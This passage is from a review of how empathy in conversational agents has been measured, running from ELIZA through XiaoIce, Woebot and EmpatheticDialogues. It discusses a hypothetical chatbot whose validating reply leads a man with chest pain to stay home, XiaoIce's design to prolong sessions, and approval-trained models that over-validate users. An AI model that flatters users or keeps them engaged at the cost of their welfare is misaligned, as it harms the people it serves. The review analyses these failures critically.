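# Artificial empathy in conversational agents: earlier studies, how it has been measured, and what the ratings show

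## What artificial empathy means and what a rating of it measures

A chatbot or other conversational agent shows artificial empathy when its replies express understanding of a person's feelings and care for that person. The term applies whether or not the system feels anything. People encounter such replies in companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, in mental-health apps, and in general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which many people now use for comfort as well as work. Researchers have tried to measure how empathic the replies are with questionnaires, ratings by strangers, comparisons with doctors and, lately, scores from other language models. Similar-looking scores can measure quite different things, partly because psychologists have never agreed on a definition of human empathy.

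### The parts of empathy, and which of them a text can show

Empathy is commonly divided into three parts, and Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) apply this division to chatbots in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*. Emotional empathy is feeling something of what another person feels while keeping track of whose feeling it is. Cognitive empathy is working out what the other person feels. Motivational empathy, which psychologists also call empathic concern or compassion, is caring about the other person's welfare and being ready to do something for it. One part can be present without the others. A skilled fraudster may understand a victim's fears very well but have no concern for the victim, and a friend may share your distress while being quite wrong about its cause.

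Of these, understanding is the easiest to check in a written reply. If a woman writes that her mother's diagnosis came as a relief after months of uncertainty, any reader can see that a reply about her shock is wrong. Readers can't check sharing in this way, because a text can only assert it. They can partly check concern, since a reply can include a useful question or a helpline number as well as kind words, but words don't show that anyone has given something up to help.

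Much of Rubin and colleagues' argument rests on that last point. People have limited time and attention, so someone who spends them on you signals that you matter. A chatbot gives up almost nothing to reply, and it would respond as warmly to anyone else. They expect AI to do well at recognising emotions, but hold that in its current form it neither shares feelings nor cares. They also describe most of their proposal as theoretical. Whether AI empathy could ever be genuine remains in dispute. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object that this question should not be judged by today's systems.

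### From the words of a reply to its effect on a life

Research on human helpers had already distinguished what a helper feels, what the helper says, and what the other person takes from it. The psychologist Barrett-Lennard described a cycle in which the helper senses the other person's experience (empathic resonance), the helper communicates that understanding (expressed empathy), and the other person perceives it or fails to (received empathy). *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* (Bouchard, MacFarlane and colleagues, 2026) uses this cycle as its framework. Whether a chatbot can perform the first step is disputed, and studies of chatbots mostly begin at the second.

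An invented case shows how much the later steps can differ. A 58-year-old man writes to a chatbot late one evening. His chest has felt tight since the afternoon, but on his last visit to the emergency department a doctor treated him as if he were wasting time, and he cannot face that again. The chatbot replies: "That sounds humiliating, and it makes sense that you dread going back. You know your own body. Try to rest tonight, and I'll be here if you want to talk. What hurt most about how they treated you?"

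A coder with a checklist would find that the reply names a feeling, offers validation and company, and asks about feelings. Its *expressed empathy*, the empathy contained in the text, is high. A stranger who reads the exchange may well give it top marks for empathy, and so may the man himself. Those marks measure its *perceived empathy*. The man may also report *feeling heard*, which means feeling understood, validated and cared for. He then stays at home with what could be a heart attack, so the *later benefit*, the effect of the exchange on his health, choices or relationships, is negative.

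The damage came from the advice to "Try to rest tonight", not from empathy as such. If the chatbot had kept the validation but advised him to call an ambulance instead, the checklist score would hardly change, even though that reply may save him and the original may kill him.

Evidence from human helpers suggests that each step needs its own test. Bouchard and colleagues recruited 198 women online to stand in for patients and showed them two genetic counselling scenarios, each with five responses that real counsellors had written to express empathy. They asked the women which response best conveyed the counsellor's understanding. Every response was chosen by at least one participant. Those containing "I'm sorry" were the most popular, with about 45% of the choices, where an even split would have given 20%. Yet only about a fifth of the people who picked them gave sympathy as the reason. About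 half of all the explanations concerned understanding, although the wording of the question may have encouraged this. The same words did not strike everyone as equally empathic, and a phrase could be popular for reasons other than the obvious one.

The connection with benefit is weaker still. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples covering 6,138 psychotherapy clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and how well the client did, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is a moderate correlation, and it doesn't establish that empathy caused the improvement, because clients who are getting better may also think more highly of their therapists. Ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist had understood the client,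 although accurate understanding is the part of empathy that is easiest to check in a text.

Empathic reflections, in which a therapist restates what the client means ("It reminds you of your heart attack"), are a staple of counselling courses. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between the presence of such reflections and the effectiveness of therapy. They suggest that timing and adjustment to the client's reaction make the difference. Reflections are something a coder can count and a language model can produce on demand.

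### The choices behind every rating

It matters a good deal who rates a reply's empathy. In chatbot studies, the rater may be the recipient, whose own situation the reply addresses; a third party, who reads an exchange meant for someone else; an expert, such as a clinician; or a model judge, a language model that scores replies against a rubric. Only the recipient knows whether the reply made them feel understood. Third parties have a practical advantage because many can rate the same exchange, so researchers can check whether they agree.

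Raters can differ widely in how much empathy they perceive in the same conversation. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients and clinicians both rated the clinician's empathy in the same consultations. Patients gave an average of 85 and clinicians gave themselves 62, and the two sets of scores were barely correlated (0.12). Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious and more satisfied afterwards, but the clinicians' own scores were not related to patients' anxiety or satisfaction.

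Researchers must also decide how much of an interaction to show the rater. A single reply is easy to collect and compare, but it doesn't reveal repetition, and a validating sentence that is welcome once may be irritating the tenth time. A whole conversation lets the rater see whether the system adjusts after being corrected. A relationship over weeks is closest to how people use companion apps, but it is by far the most expensive to study.

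Studies also differ in whether raters give one score, fill in a questionnaire with many items, or pick a favourite. The forced choice in the genetic counselling study ranks the replies but doesn't measure how empathetic they were, so one of the five would have won even if all were poor. A score of "4 out of 5 for empathy" also means little unless the reader knows whether the comparison was with a hurried doctor, a trained counsellor, an older chatbot or no reply at all.

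### Instruments borrowed from research on people

Early researchers often measured artificial empathy with questionnaires that psychologists and doctors had designed for humans. Three of these questionnaires recur, and each was designed for a specific purpose.

In Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index, from the early 1980s, people describe themselves on 28 items in four groups of seven. Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* page lists the groups as perspective taking, empathic concern, personal distress and fantasy (imagining oneself into stories). A typical item reads "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me". The index measures stable traits, as *Factors associated with empathy among medical students* points out, not the empathy that someone expresses in a given situation. A more basic obstacle for machines, as Yalçın (2019) notes in *Evaluating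 Empathy in Artificial Agents*, is that the method depends on self-report, and an artificial agent has no tendencies of feeling to report. The index can still describe the human raters in a chatbot study.

In the CARE measure (Consultation and Relational Empathy), the patient rates the doctor after a consultation by answering ten questions that begin "How was the doctor at …", on a scale from poor to excellent. It is meant to assess "relational empathy", which *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* defines as the ability to understand the patient's situation and feelings, to communicate that understanding and check that it is right, and to act on it in a helpful way. Acting helpfully requires more than kind words, so on a strict reading the reply to the man with the tight chest should lose marks on that part, provided he could tell the advice was bad.

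The Working Alliance Inventory has the widest scope of the three. *The generalizability of the psychoanalytic concept of the working alliance* (Bordin, 1979) described the alliance between therapist and client as agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and a bond. *An exploratory study of the working alliance*, Horvath's 1981 thesis at the University of British Columbia, turned this description into a questionnaire for both parties. Empathy correlated closely with Bond scores and moderately with Goal scores, but was fairly independent of Task scores, which reflect whether the client finds the work of therapy relevant. Task scores nevertheless appeared to be the best predictor of outcome among all the client ratings, including empathy. Horvath had few participants for the number of variables and asked for a replication, so this finding is tentative. *How do users of a mental health app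 conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* reports that researchers have since given the inventory to users of a self-guided app and obtained scores comparable to those from therapy with a human. A high total score may reflect useful exercises as much as a sense of being understood.

A scale for feeling heard came much later. Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023), in *Feeling heard*, define it as having a voice and feeling that others receive one's communication with attention, empathy, respect and mutual understanding. Empathy is therefore only one of five components. In surveys of 194 Dutch and 1,000 American adults, the components behaved as a single thing, which eight questions were enough to measure. The scale predicted what people intended to do in their conversations, which is not the same as predicting how they fared afterwards.

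Scales made specially for machines came later, as researchers ran into the limits of borrowing.

### Reading the numbers

Most of these instruments use a *Likert scale*, a statement or question with ordered answers, say from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Researchers usually average the answers, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though nobody knows whether they are equal. Also, when nearly everyone scores high, a scale can no longer separate good from very good. *The consultation and relational empathy (CARE) measure* (2004) reports that patients' answers in the first pilot clustered so heavily at the favourable end that the developers revised the questions.

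To compare results from different scales, researchers use the *standardised mean difference*, the gap between two averages divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If chatbot replies average 3.8 for empathy and doctors' replies average 3.3, with a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average chatbot reply scores higher than about 69% of the doctors' replies. The same half-point gap with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a d of 2. A large d can therefore mean that the two groups' averages were far apart, or only that scores within each group varied very little. A correlation r converts to d by the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so Elliott and colleagues' correlation of 0.28 for therapists becomes a d of 0.58.

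*Weighted kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A simple percentage overstates their agreement because it includes matches expected by chance. Suppose two people each call 90 out of 100 replies empathic and their verdicts match on 84. Two people assigning the label at random at that rate would match on 82, on average. Kappa is the gain over chance as a share of the possible gain, here (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The weighted version suits ordered scales because it penalises large disagreements more. With the common squared weights, a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as heavily as a 4 against a 5. A low kappa may mean that the instructions were vague, or that people really do differ over what is empathic, as the women in the genetic counselling study did.

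Raters can agree closely without rating empathy, since they might all be rewarding length or politeness. A measure has *construct validity* if it captures the thing it is named after. Researchers test this by checking that its scores correlate strongly with other measures of the same thing and weakly with measures of different things. The final CARE questionnaire correlated at about 0.85 with two older empathy scales, which is evidence of its validity if those scales are themselves valid.

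Researchers in language technology often don't define empathy clearly. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 papers on empathy in text. In 28 of them, the definition was missing, vague, or left for the reader to infer from the task. Without a stated definition, nobody can check whether a score reflects empathy. The most common evaluation, used in 19 papers, was a single label or rating that covered only the emotional side of empathy. Only eight papers used several items covering both feeling and understanding.

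### User interests and societal interests

The *user's interests* are whatever leaves the user better off over time, by standards the user would endorse on reflection. Under this definition, neither momentary approval nor an expert's private opinion of how the user ought to live determines what those interests are. Because these interests are hard to observe directly, researchers use proxies such as symptoms, loneliness, or whether the person sought care when it was needed.

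A user's immediate approval is some evidence that a reply serves these interests. Comfort is worth having in itself, and the cancer patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious after the consultation. But users rate a reply before seeing its consequences, and they often lack the knowledge to recognize a bad one, which may be why they asked. The man with the tight chest would rate the soothing reply above a blunt order to call an ambulance, but a week later he would probably rate the order higher.

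The gap matters more when developers train models on such approval. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that current training rewards responses people perceive as warm and empathic, and that this encourages excessive validation, which can reinforce mistaken or delusional beliefs. Their article synthesizes existing literature, presents no new data on the systems themselves, and includes untested hypotheses.

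*Societal interests* are the effects on people other than the user and on shared conditions such as fairness, privacy and human relationships. A user's approval is even weaker evidence about these effects. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother can judge how supported she feels, but the chatbot has heard only her side. Her rating doesn't measure how the advice affects her brother, even though it may end their relationship.

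## From ELIZA to therapy chatbots, 1966 to 2020

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, in the mid-1960s to study conversation between people and machines. Some users felt understood by ELIZA, although it kept almost nothing of what they told it. Later researchers designed agents to display concern and tried to measure how this affected people.

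### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

ELIZA's best-known script imitates a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged therapists to reflect a client's feelings back. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method by describing a foreigner with a good ear and very little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. The program does the same by splitting the sentence after "I am" and putting a stock phrase in front of the remainder, regardless of what the remainder means.

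ELIZA builds its replies from lists of rules attached to keywords. If a user types "You are very helpful", the program swaps "you" for "I" to get "I are very helpful" and fetches the rules for the keyword "you". The first rule requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second requires "I are" with anything before and after it, so it succeeds, and the program splits the sentence into four parts: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very helpful". It then puts the fourth part after a stock opening and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time a sentence fits that pattern, ELIZA uses the next opening on the list, which delays repetition.

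Two refinements make ELIZA's replies seem attentive. First, the program ranks keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", it responds to "everybody" rather than "I", because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, and it asks who. Second, it stores some statements containing "my" and brings them back when a later input contains no keyword. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a young woman says early on that her boyfriend "made me come here". Much later she types only "Bullies". ELIZA finds no keyword, so it asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come, a question that looks like a therapist's insight.

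In the same conversation, the woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. The program dropped the "He says" and so treated his opinion as fact. She then agrees that she is unhappy, so the mistake passes unnoticed. Anyone coding the text for expressed empathy would probably still count the reply as empathetic.

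Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Users also told it private things. According to an often repeated account, his secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the conversation logs. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* refers to this wish for privacy. People now use the term *ELIZA effect* for the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of its words.

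Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users kept feeling heard and understood because they themselves supplied the knowledge and insight that its replies lacked. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and he answers "Tell me about boats", you assume that he knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. Perceived empathy can therefore come from what a person assumes about the listener as well as from the reply itself.

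This worried him because people who so easily believe that a program understands them may also credit it with judgment, and "a certain danger lurks there". He argued that the test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, not whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA's replies concealed its misunderstandings, but a useful system would have to reveal them so that the user could correct it. His evidence was observational, with no comparison group. He suggested experiments, such as varying what people believe about who is answering, but the 1966 paper reports no results from any.

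### Experiments on frustration, concern and stress

*This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 2002) tested whether a computer could relieve frustration it had caused. The 70 participants were split into three groups. The first used a text-only agent that asked how they felt, answered with sympathy and an apology, and let them correct it. The second could report the problem and vent their feelings but got no sympathetic answer. For the third, the computer ignored feelings altogether. The venting group was a useful control, because people might feel better simply from complaining.

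The behavioural measure was how long people then chose to keep using the system that had frustrated them. Those who had used the sympathetic agent continued longer than either of the other groups. Picard (2005) reported that the difference was significant (p < 0.01) and held across age and gender. Longer use is a reasonable sign of reduced frustration, though some people may have felt obliged to give an apologetic machine another try. In *Computer Response to User Frustration*, a thesis on the same research, Klein concluded only that people may benefit emotionally in the short term.

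*Computers that care* (Brave, Nass and Hutchinson, 2005) tested whether people respond to an agent's concern for them or to any show of emotion, which might please them simply by making the agent seem more alive. Each of 96 people met one version of an on-screen agent, which expressed emotion about the user's fortunes, about its own, about both or about neither. Emotion about the user's fortunes, which the study called empathic, made people rate the agent as more likeable, trustworthy and caring, and they felt more supported. Emotion about the agent's own fortunes had no such effect. These outcomes were all users' impressions, so they don't show whether the agent deserved the extra trust.

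Researchers who distrusted ratings measured physiological signals such as heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Prendinger's *Estimating User Affect and Focus of Attention from Physiological Signals* describes such signals as primarily involuntary, which makes them hard to fake. The Empathic Companion, an animated character, accompanied users through a virtual job interview. Its software read skin conductance and muscle activity in real time, interpreted them as emotions, and responded with empathic feedback. In an exploratory study of users' skin conductance and heart rate, Prendinger and Ishizuka (2005) could not show an overall positive effect. An earlier paper from the same group, Mori, Prendinger and colleagues' *Using Bio-signals to Track the Effects of a Character-based Interface*, had suggested that an empathic character may significantly reduce frustration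 and stress.

These signals are also ambiguous. Skin conductance rises with both excitement and fear, and a calm reading may come from a person who feels comforted or from one who has stopped paying attention. Lower stress is not always the goal either, since a slightly nervous candidate may prepare better for a real interview.

### A month with an exercise coach

A single session is a poor guide to how people will feel about an agent after weeks of use. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Bickmore and Picard reasoned that Microsoft's animated Office Assistant must have done well in short trials to reach the market, yet many users came to loathe it. They also reported a month-long controlled experiment that recorded both how people felt about an agent and what they did.

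Laura was an animated exercise adviser who spoke with users for about ten minutes a day. Users picked their answers from menus because the speech and language software of the time couldn't handle free conversation. All 101 participants recorded their activity, wore pedometers, and received progress charts and educational pages. A randomly chosen third got nothing more, another third also talked to a businesslike Laura, and the rest also talked to a "relational" Laura. The relational version added small talk, daily exchanges about feelings, humour, references to earlier conversations, and warmer body language. For example, if a user chose "I'm not feeling so great", Laura said she was sorry and asked to hear more.

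Bickmore and Picard measured users' relationship with Laura using the Working Alliance Inventory, which they adapted slightly to suit a machine. They reworded one item to state that Laura understood the user "at least in the best way she can".

| Measure | No agent | Businesslike Laura | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond score, day 27 | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
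| Chose a sentimental farewell, day 30 | – | 35% | 69% |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes' activity, days 22–30 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Steps a day, days 22–30 | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes' activity, two weeks after the end | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The relational version of Laura scored higher on bond, liking and farewells, and its users were keener to continue with her, both on the last day and two weeks later. The difference in bond was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations on day 27, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. Exercise did not differ significantly between the three groups. All three became more active during the programme, then less active once it ended. Two weeks later, 63% of those who finished the study were at or below their starting level, and the drop was sharpest among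 users of the relational Laura.

The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, as Bickmore and Picard note, but the averages for exercise slightly favoured the businesslike version, so there was no trend towards a benefit from the relational one. The researchers also suggest that a stronger bond may not be enough unless agreement on tasks and goals improves too, and the two versions scored no differently on either. That fits Horvath's tentative finding that Task scores best predicted outcome in human therapy.

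The one encouraging result came from the 45 least active participants. By the end of the study, those who talked to either version of Laura exceeded 30 minutes of activity on 5.7 days a week, compared with 3.4 days for those with no agent. Bickmore and Picard chose this subgroup only after the study had started, so the result needs replication. Even if it holds, it supports daily conversations about exercise, whether or not the agent shows empathy.

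Most of the users interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point during the month, even though the scripts varied from day to day. A few said the repetition made them less motivated to exercise.

One participant described Laura as a computer character who might have no feelings, and added, "it worked for me and I'm happy". That person may be right about the benefit, but users' reports as a group were an unreliable guide to whether Laura helped. When asked who had helped them most to exercise, more users named Laura than named friends, family or a workout partner, not counting those who chose none of these. Yet across the whole sample, people with an agent did not exercise significantly more than people without one.

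The trial shows that a design can improve people's relationship with an agent without a detectable improvement in the behaviour they signed up to change, so a bond score should not substitute for measuring the outcome that the bond is supposed to produce. The trial doesn't show that relationships with agents are useless, and it doesn't isolate empathy, which was one of eight features that differed between the two Lauras. Bickmore and Picard also warned that agents that earn trust could become powerful tools for marketers and might replace human relationships instead of adding to them.

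### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion meant to form long-term emotional connections with its users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that it had reached more than 660 million users in five countries by 2018. Its persona in China was an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic and affectionate.

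XiaoIce had a separate module for empathy. When a user wrote something, the module first filled in missing context, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. Classifiers then labelled the user's topic, intention, opinion and emotion, and the module listed these labels with what the system knew about the user's age, interests and personality. It used this list to make a second one describing how XiaoIce should respond, for instance by staying on the topic and sounding positive. Other components used both lists to find or generate candidate replies and to rank them. Eventually, 70% of the replies came from XiaoIce's own past conversations.

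XiaoIce was a more serious attempt at recognising feelings than ELIZA's keyword matching, but its developers judged it mainly by *conversation-turns per session* (CPS), the average number of turns between user and chatbot in a session. XiaoIce averaged 23, which Zhou and colleagues describe as higher than other chatbots and even human conversations. They also proposed a looser standard, under which a machine can be called empathetic if a person enjoys its company, but this makes perceived empathy the same thing as enjoyment.

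The developers considered how a chatbot might inflate the figure. A bot that keeps asking "what do you mean?" can prolong a single conversation, but users soon tire of it, so the developers averaged turns over one to six months and also counted active users. This is a sensible defence against such tricks, but it doesn't protect against unhealthy attachment, because a person who has become dependent on a chatbot also comes back for months and talks at length.

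Two users who each average 23 conversation-turns per session (CPS) have the same score, even if one talks through a bad day, feels better, and rings a friend, while the other has stopped ringing friends. A third user who gets good advice in four turns and leaves lowers the average. Telling these users apart would require information from outside the chat, such as how lonely they are, whom else they see, and whether they are glad of the time they spent.

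Examples from the developers' papers show how easily the figure can be misread. In one, a user says he is going to bed, XiaoIce mentions a pop star and offers a song, and the conversation continues. Zhou and colleagues present this as a successful change of topic when a user was about to leave. In another, a user starts by testing the chatbot's functions, is talking to it almost daily within seven weeks, and two weeks later prefers it whenever he needs someone to talk to. He may have gained a source of comfort or lost the habit of turning to people, and the transcript doesn't show which. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) lists a session in China of 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours. It treats long sessions like this as proof of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives, but a session that long might equally be a reason to check on the person.

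In a test on users of the Chinese social network Weibo, Zhou and colleagues found that XiaoIce's empathy module did not significantly change the main metric, conversation turns per session (CPS). Active users grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues credit the module with this growth, but they give no matching figure for users without it, and a popular service can grow for many other reasons. A separate component that changed the subject when the user seemed bored increased CPS by 0.5 turns. Half a century earlier, Weizenbaum had warned that keeping a conversation going was no test of understanding. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) still describes a longer engaging conversation as typically better under XiaoIce's metric.

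### Woebot and symptoms of depression

Woebot's developers aimed to treat a problem, so their work could be judged by a clinical measure. In short daily chats, the chatbot delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. It followed a decision tree with prepared replies. If a user reported loneliness, it said it was sorry and that everyone feels a little lonely sometimes. It told users at the start that it was closer to an interactive self-help book than to a person.

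Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. They randomly assigned 34 to the chatbot Woebot and 36 to a US National Institute of Mental Health ebook on depression in college students. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, which scores depression from 0 to 27, and questionnaires on anxiety and mood before the trial and about two weeks later.

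After two weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the ebook group, a standardised mean difference of 0.44. The Woebot group had started slightly worse, at 14.3 against 13.3. Its improvement was useful, but its average stayed in the range for moderate depression. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety or in positive or negative mood.

This was better evidence of benefit than any count of conversation turns, but the trial was small and had serious weaknesses. Participants knew which treatment they had received and scored their own symptoms. The dropout rate was 31% in the ebook group and 9% in the Woebot group, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. They did not follow anyone beyond the two weeks. Some of the researchers worked for Woebot Labs, which made the product.

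The trial also cannot show whether empathy helped, because Woebot offered CBT exercises, daily reminders, mood charts and goals as well as kind words, and the ebook offered none of these. When asked for the best thing about Woebot, seven participants named its empathy or personality, nine the daily check-ins and twelve what they had learned. The most common complaint was that it misunderstood unexpected answers. Isolating the effect of the empathic lines would have required comparing Woebot with a version that delivered the same exercises without them.

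Users checked in with the chatbot an average of 12 times over the two weeks and rated their satisfaction at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the ebook. In a later survey of people using the app, the average bond score was 3.84, close to the 4.0 and 3.8 recorded for individual and group CBT with a therapist, MobiHealthNews reported in *Mental health chatbot does best when acknowledging it's not human*. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* reports that users were invited to answer within three to five days of registering. A score this close to those for human therapy is impressive after less than a week, but it also suggests that people can give such a score well before anyone knows whether the treatment is working.

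Later comparisons had mixed results. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of earlier research, includes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot did no worse against depression than a CBT group led by a clinician. But Eltahawy and colleagues compared Woebot with a journaling app, basic educational material and ELIZA, and found no difference among the four in depression, anxiety or mood, as Mad in America reported. This doesn't prove that the four are equally effective, but if Woebot's empathy and CBT content had a large effect of their own, it should have done better than a 1960s program that offers neither advice nor exercises.

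### Human words in a machine's mouth

Woebot's sympathy was generic. In *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent that could respond to the details of a person's situation. Software could not yet write such replies from scratch, so they reused replies from Koko, a peer-support service where users described stressful situations and other users wrote back. They had about 73,000 posts and 340,000 replies, after removing replies that recipients had rated "bad".

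When a new post arrived, the system searched for an old one with similar distinctive words, then compared the meanings of the two posts using numerical representations of words. If the meanings were close enough, the chatbot presented a well-rated reply to the old post as its own. The researchers set the similarity threshold so that the chatbot would answer only about one post in ten. Recipients then rated the reply as good, ok or bad, which is a rating of quality and not strictly of empathy.

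Recipients rated 79% of the agent's 3,770 replies as ok or good. They were significantly more likely to rate a reply as good when it came from a peer, even though the agent answered only posts for which it had found a close match. Some of its failures were obvious, because even a sincere, well-written reply can fail when it was written for somebody else. A boy who feared spoiling things with a girl he liked received advice written for a girl, and the agent sometimes passed on first-person stories of struggles that a machine could not have had.

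In a separate experiment with 1,284 people, Morris and colleagues held the quality of the replies constant and varied only whether they were labelled as written by a human or a machine. People preferred the replies labelled human (p = 0.02), so part of the agent's disadvantage came from the label rather than the wording. Fifty years earlier, Weizenbaum had proposed varying what people believe about the author. The result is compatible with the ELIZA effect, since a person can feel understood by a program and still value the same sentence more when it comes from a human.

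### What each kind of measure could detect

By 2020 researchers had tried four main kinds of measure, but each could miss the danger when a soothing chatbot advised the man with the tight chest to rest. In a self-report, he may well rate the reply highly. Physiological sensors don't depend on his politeness and could record whether the reply calmed him, but a falling stress level would look like success. An engagement count would rise if the chatbot ended on a question that kept him typing. If he survived, a depression questionnaire two weeks later could show whether his mood had improved, but it has no item about whether he sought help for his chest.

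Each of these measures can be the right one for a narrower question. Symptom scores come closest to the user's interests when the user wants to change those symptoms. The larger gap was in how researchers combined measures with experiments. Brave and colleagues varied empathy by itself but recorded only impressions of the agent. Fitzpatrick and colleagues recorded symptoms but compared a whole product with an ebook. Bickmore and Picard came closest to filling the gap, with a month of data on both feelings and behaviour, and in their trial the two diverged.

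## Datasets, crowd ratings and coding schemes, 2018 to 2023

Around 2018, researchers began training neural networks to write sympathetic replies by imitating conversations between people. They needed thousands of example conversations and a quick way to score thousands of replies. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, supplied most of the examples and many of the scores.

### EmpatheticDialogues

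Much of the conversation available for training agents came from sites such as Reddit, where strangers can be callous. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced an alternative, EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 short conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds.

The 810 workers were all in the United States and were hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each picked an emotion word, such as "proud" or "afraid", and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. Workers then chatted in pairs, taking turns as speaker and listener. The listener couldn't see the emotion word or the description, and had to work out the feeling from the speaker's messages. Conversations averaged 4.3 messages, so a typical listener wrote two.

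Workers chose from a list of 32 emotions. After the first rounds, they had to choose from the least used ones, which kept the set fairly even. The most common label, "surprised", covers 5.1% of the training conversations, and the rarest, "faithful", covers 1.9%. This means a model is trained on uncommon feelings too, but the proportions are a poor guide to which feelings people bring to a chatbot. The listeners had instructions to be empathetic but no training in how to help anyone.

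Rashkin and colleagues tried a retrieval model, which picks a reply from a stock of existing sentences, and a generative model, which writes a reply word by word. Both were first trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. Fine-tuning, a second round of training, then adjusted each model to make the human listener's actual next message more probable, given the conversation so far. This trained the models to produce what a crowdworker would be likely to say at that point, without taking into account whether the speaker felt better afterwards.

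Fine-tuning taught the generative model to acknowledge a feeling and ask a short question. When a speaker said that someone had come to the door with a gun, the model trained only on Reddit gave a reply questioning whether this was a joke. The fine-tuned model replied, "Oh no! What did you do?"

A model trained to predict the listeners' replies could also pick up their clichés. In conversations labelled "sad" or "devastated", the listeners' most common content words were "sorry", "oh" and "hear", so "I'm sorry to hear that" is a safe guess for the reply to almost any bad news.

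### Three questions for a stranger

To compare the models, other crowdworkers read replies to conversations that the models had not seen in training. They answered three questions on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much):

- **Empathy:** did the reply show understanding of the speaker's feelings?
- **Relevance:** was it appropriate to the conversation and on topic?
- **Fluency:** was it understandable, and did the language seem accurate?

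Each model received at least 100 ratings.

| Source of the reply | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model, Reddit training only | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Generative model, fine-tuned | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Retrieval model, choosing from Reddit replies | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.14 |
| Same model, choosing from EmpatheticDialogues replies | 3.45 | 3.55 | 4.47 |
| Retrieval model, fine-tuned | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
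| Human listener | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

Fine-tuning the generative model took about an hour and raised its empathy score by almost a point. The retrieval model gained 0.63 points without further training, just from having kinder sentences to choose from. A model could therefore score higher without getting better at working out what people felt.

The empathy question may also have measured something broader than empathy. For the models in the table, empathy and relevance scores are never more than about 0.2 apart, and a rater who finds a reply off topic is unlikely to call it understanding. The highest empathy score for any model, 4.03, went to a larger retrieval model given a guess at the topic of each message. With a guess at the speaker's emotion instead, the score was 3.93, but the difference is not reliable. If the question had measured only the understanding of feelings, the emotion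 guess might have been expected to help more.

All these ratings came from third parties judging a single reply, not from the speaker. But the method was cheap and easy to copy, and it spread. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 empathetic dialogue systems, 13 of which used EmpatheticDialogues. People also evaluated most of the 21 by rating replies on scales or picking the better of two systems.

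### ESConv and ratings of distress

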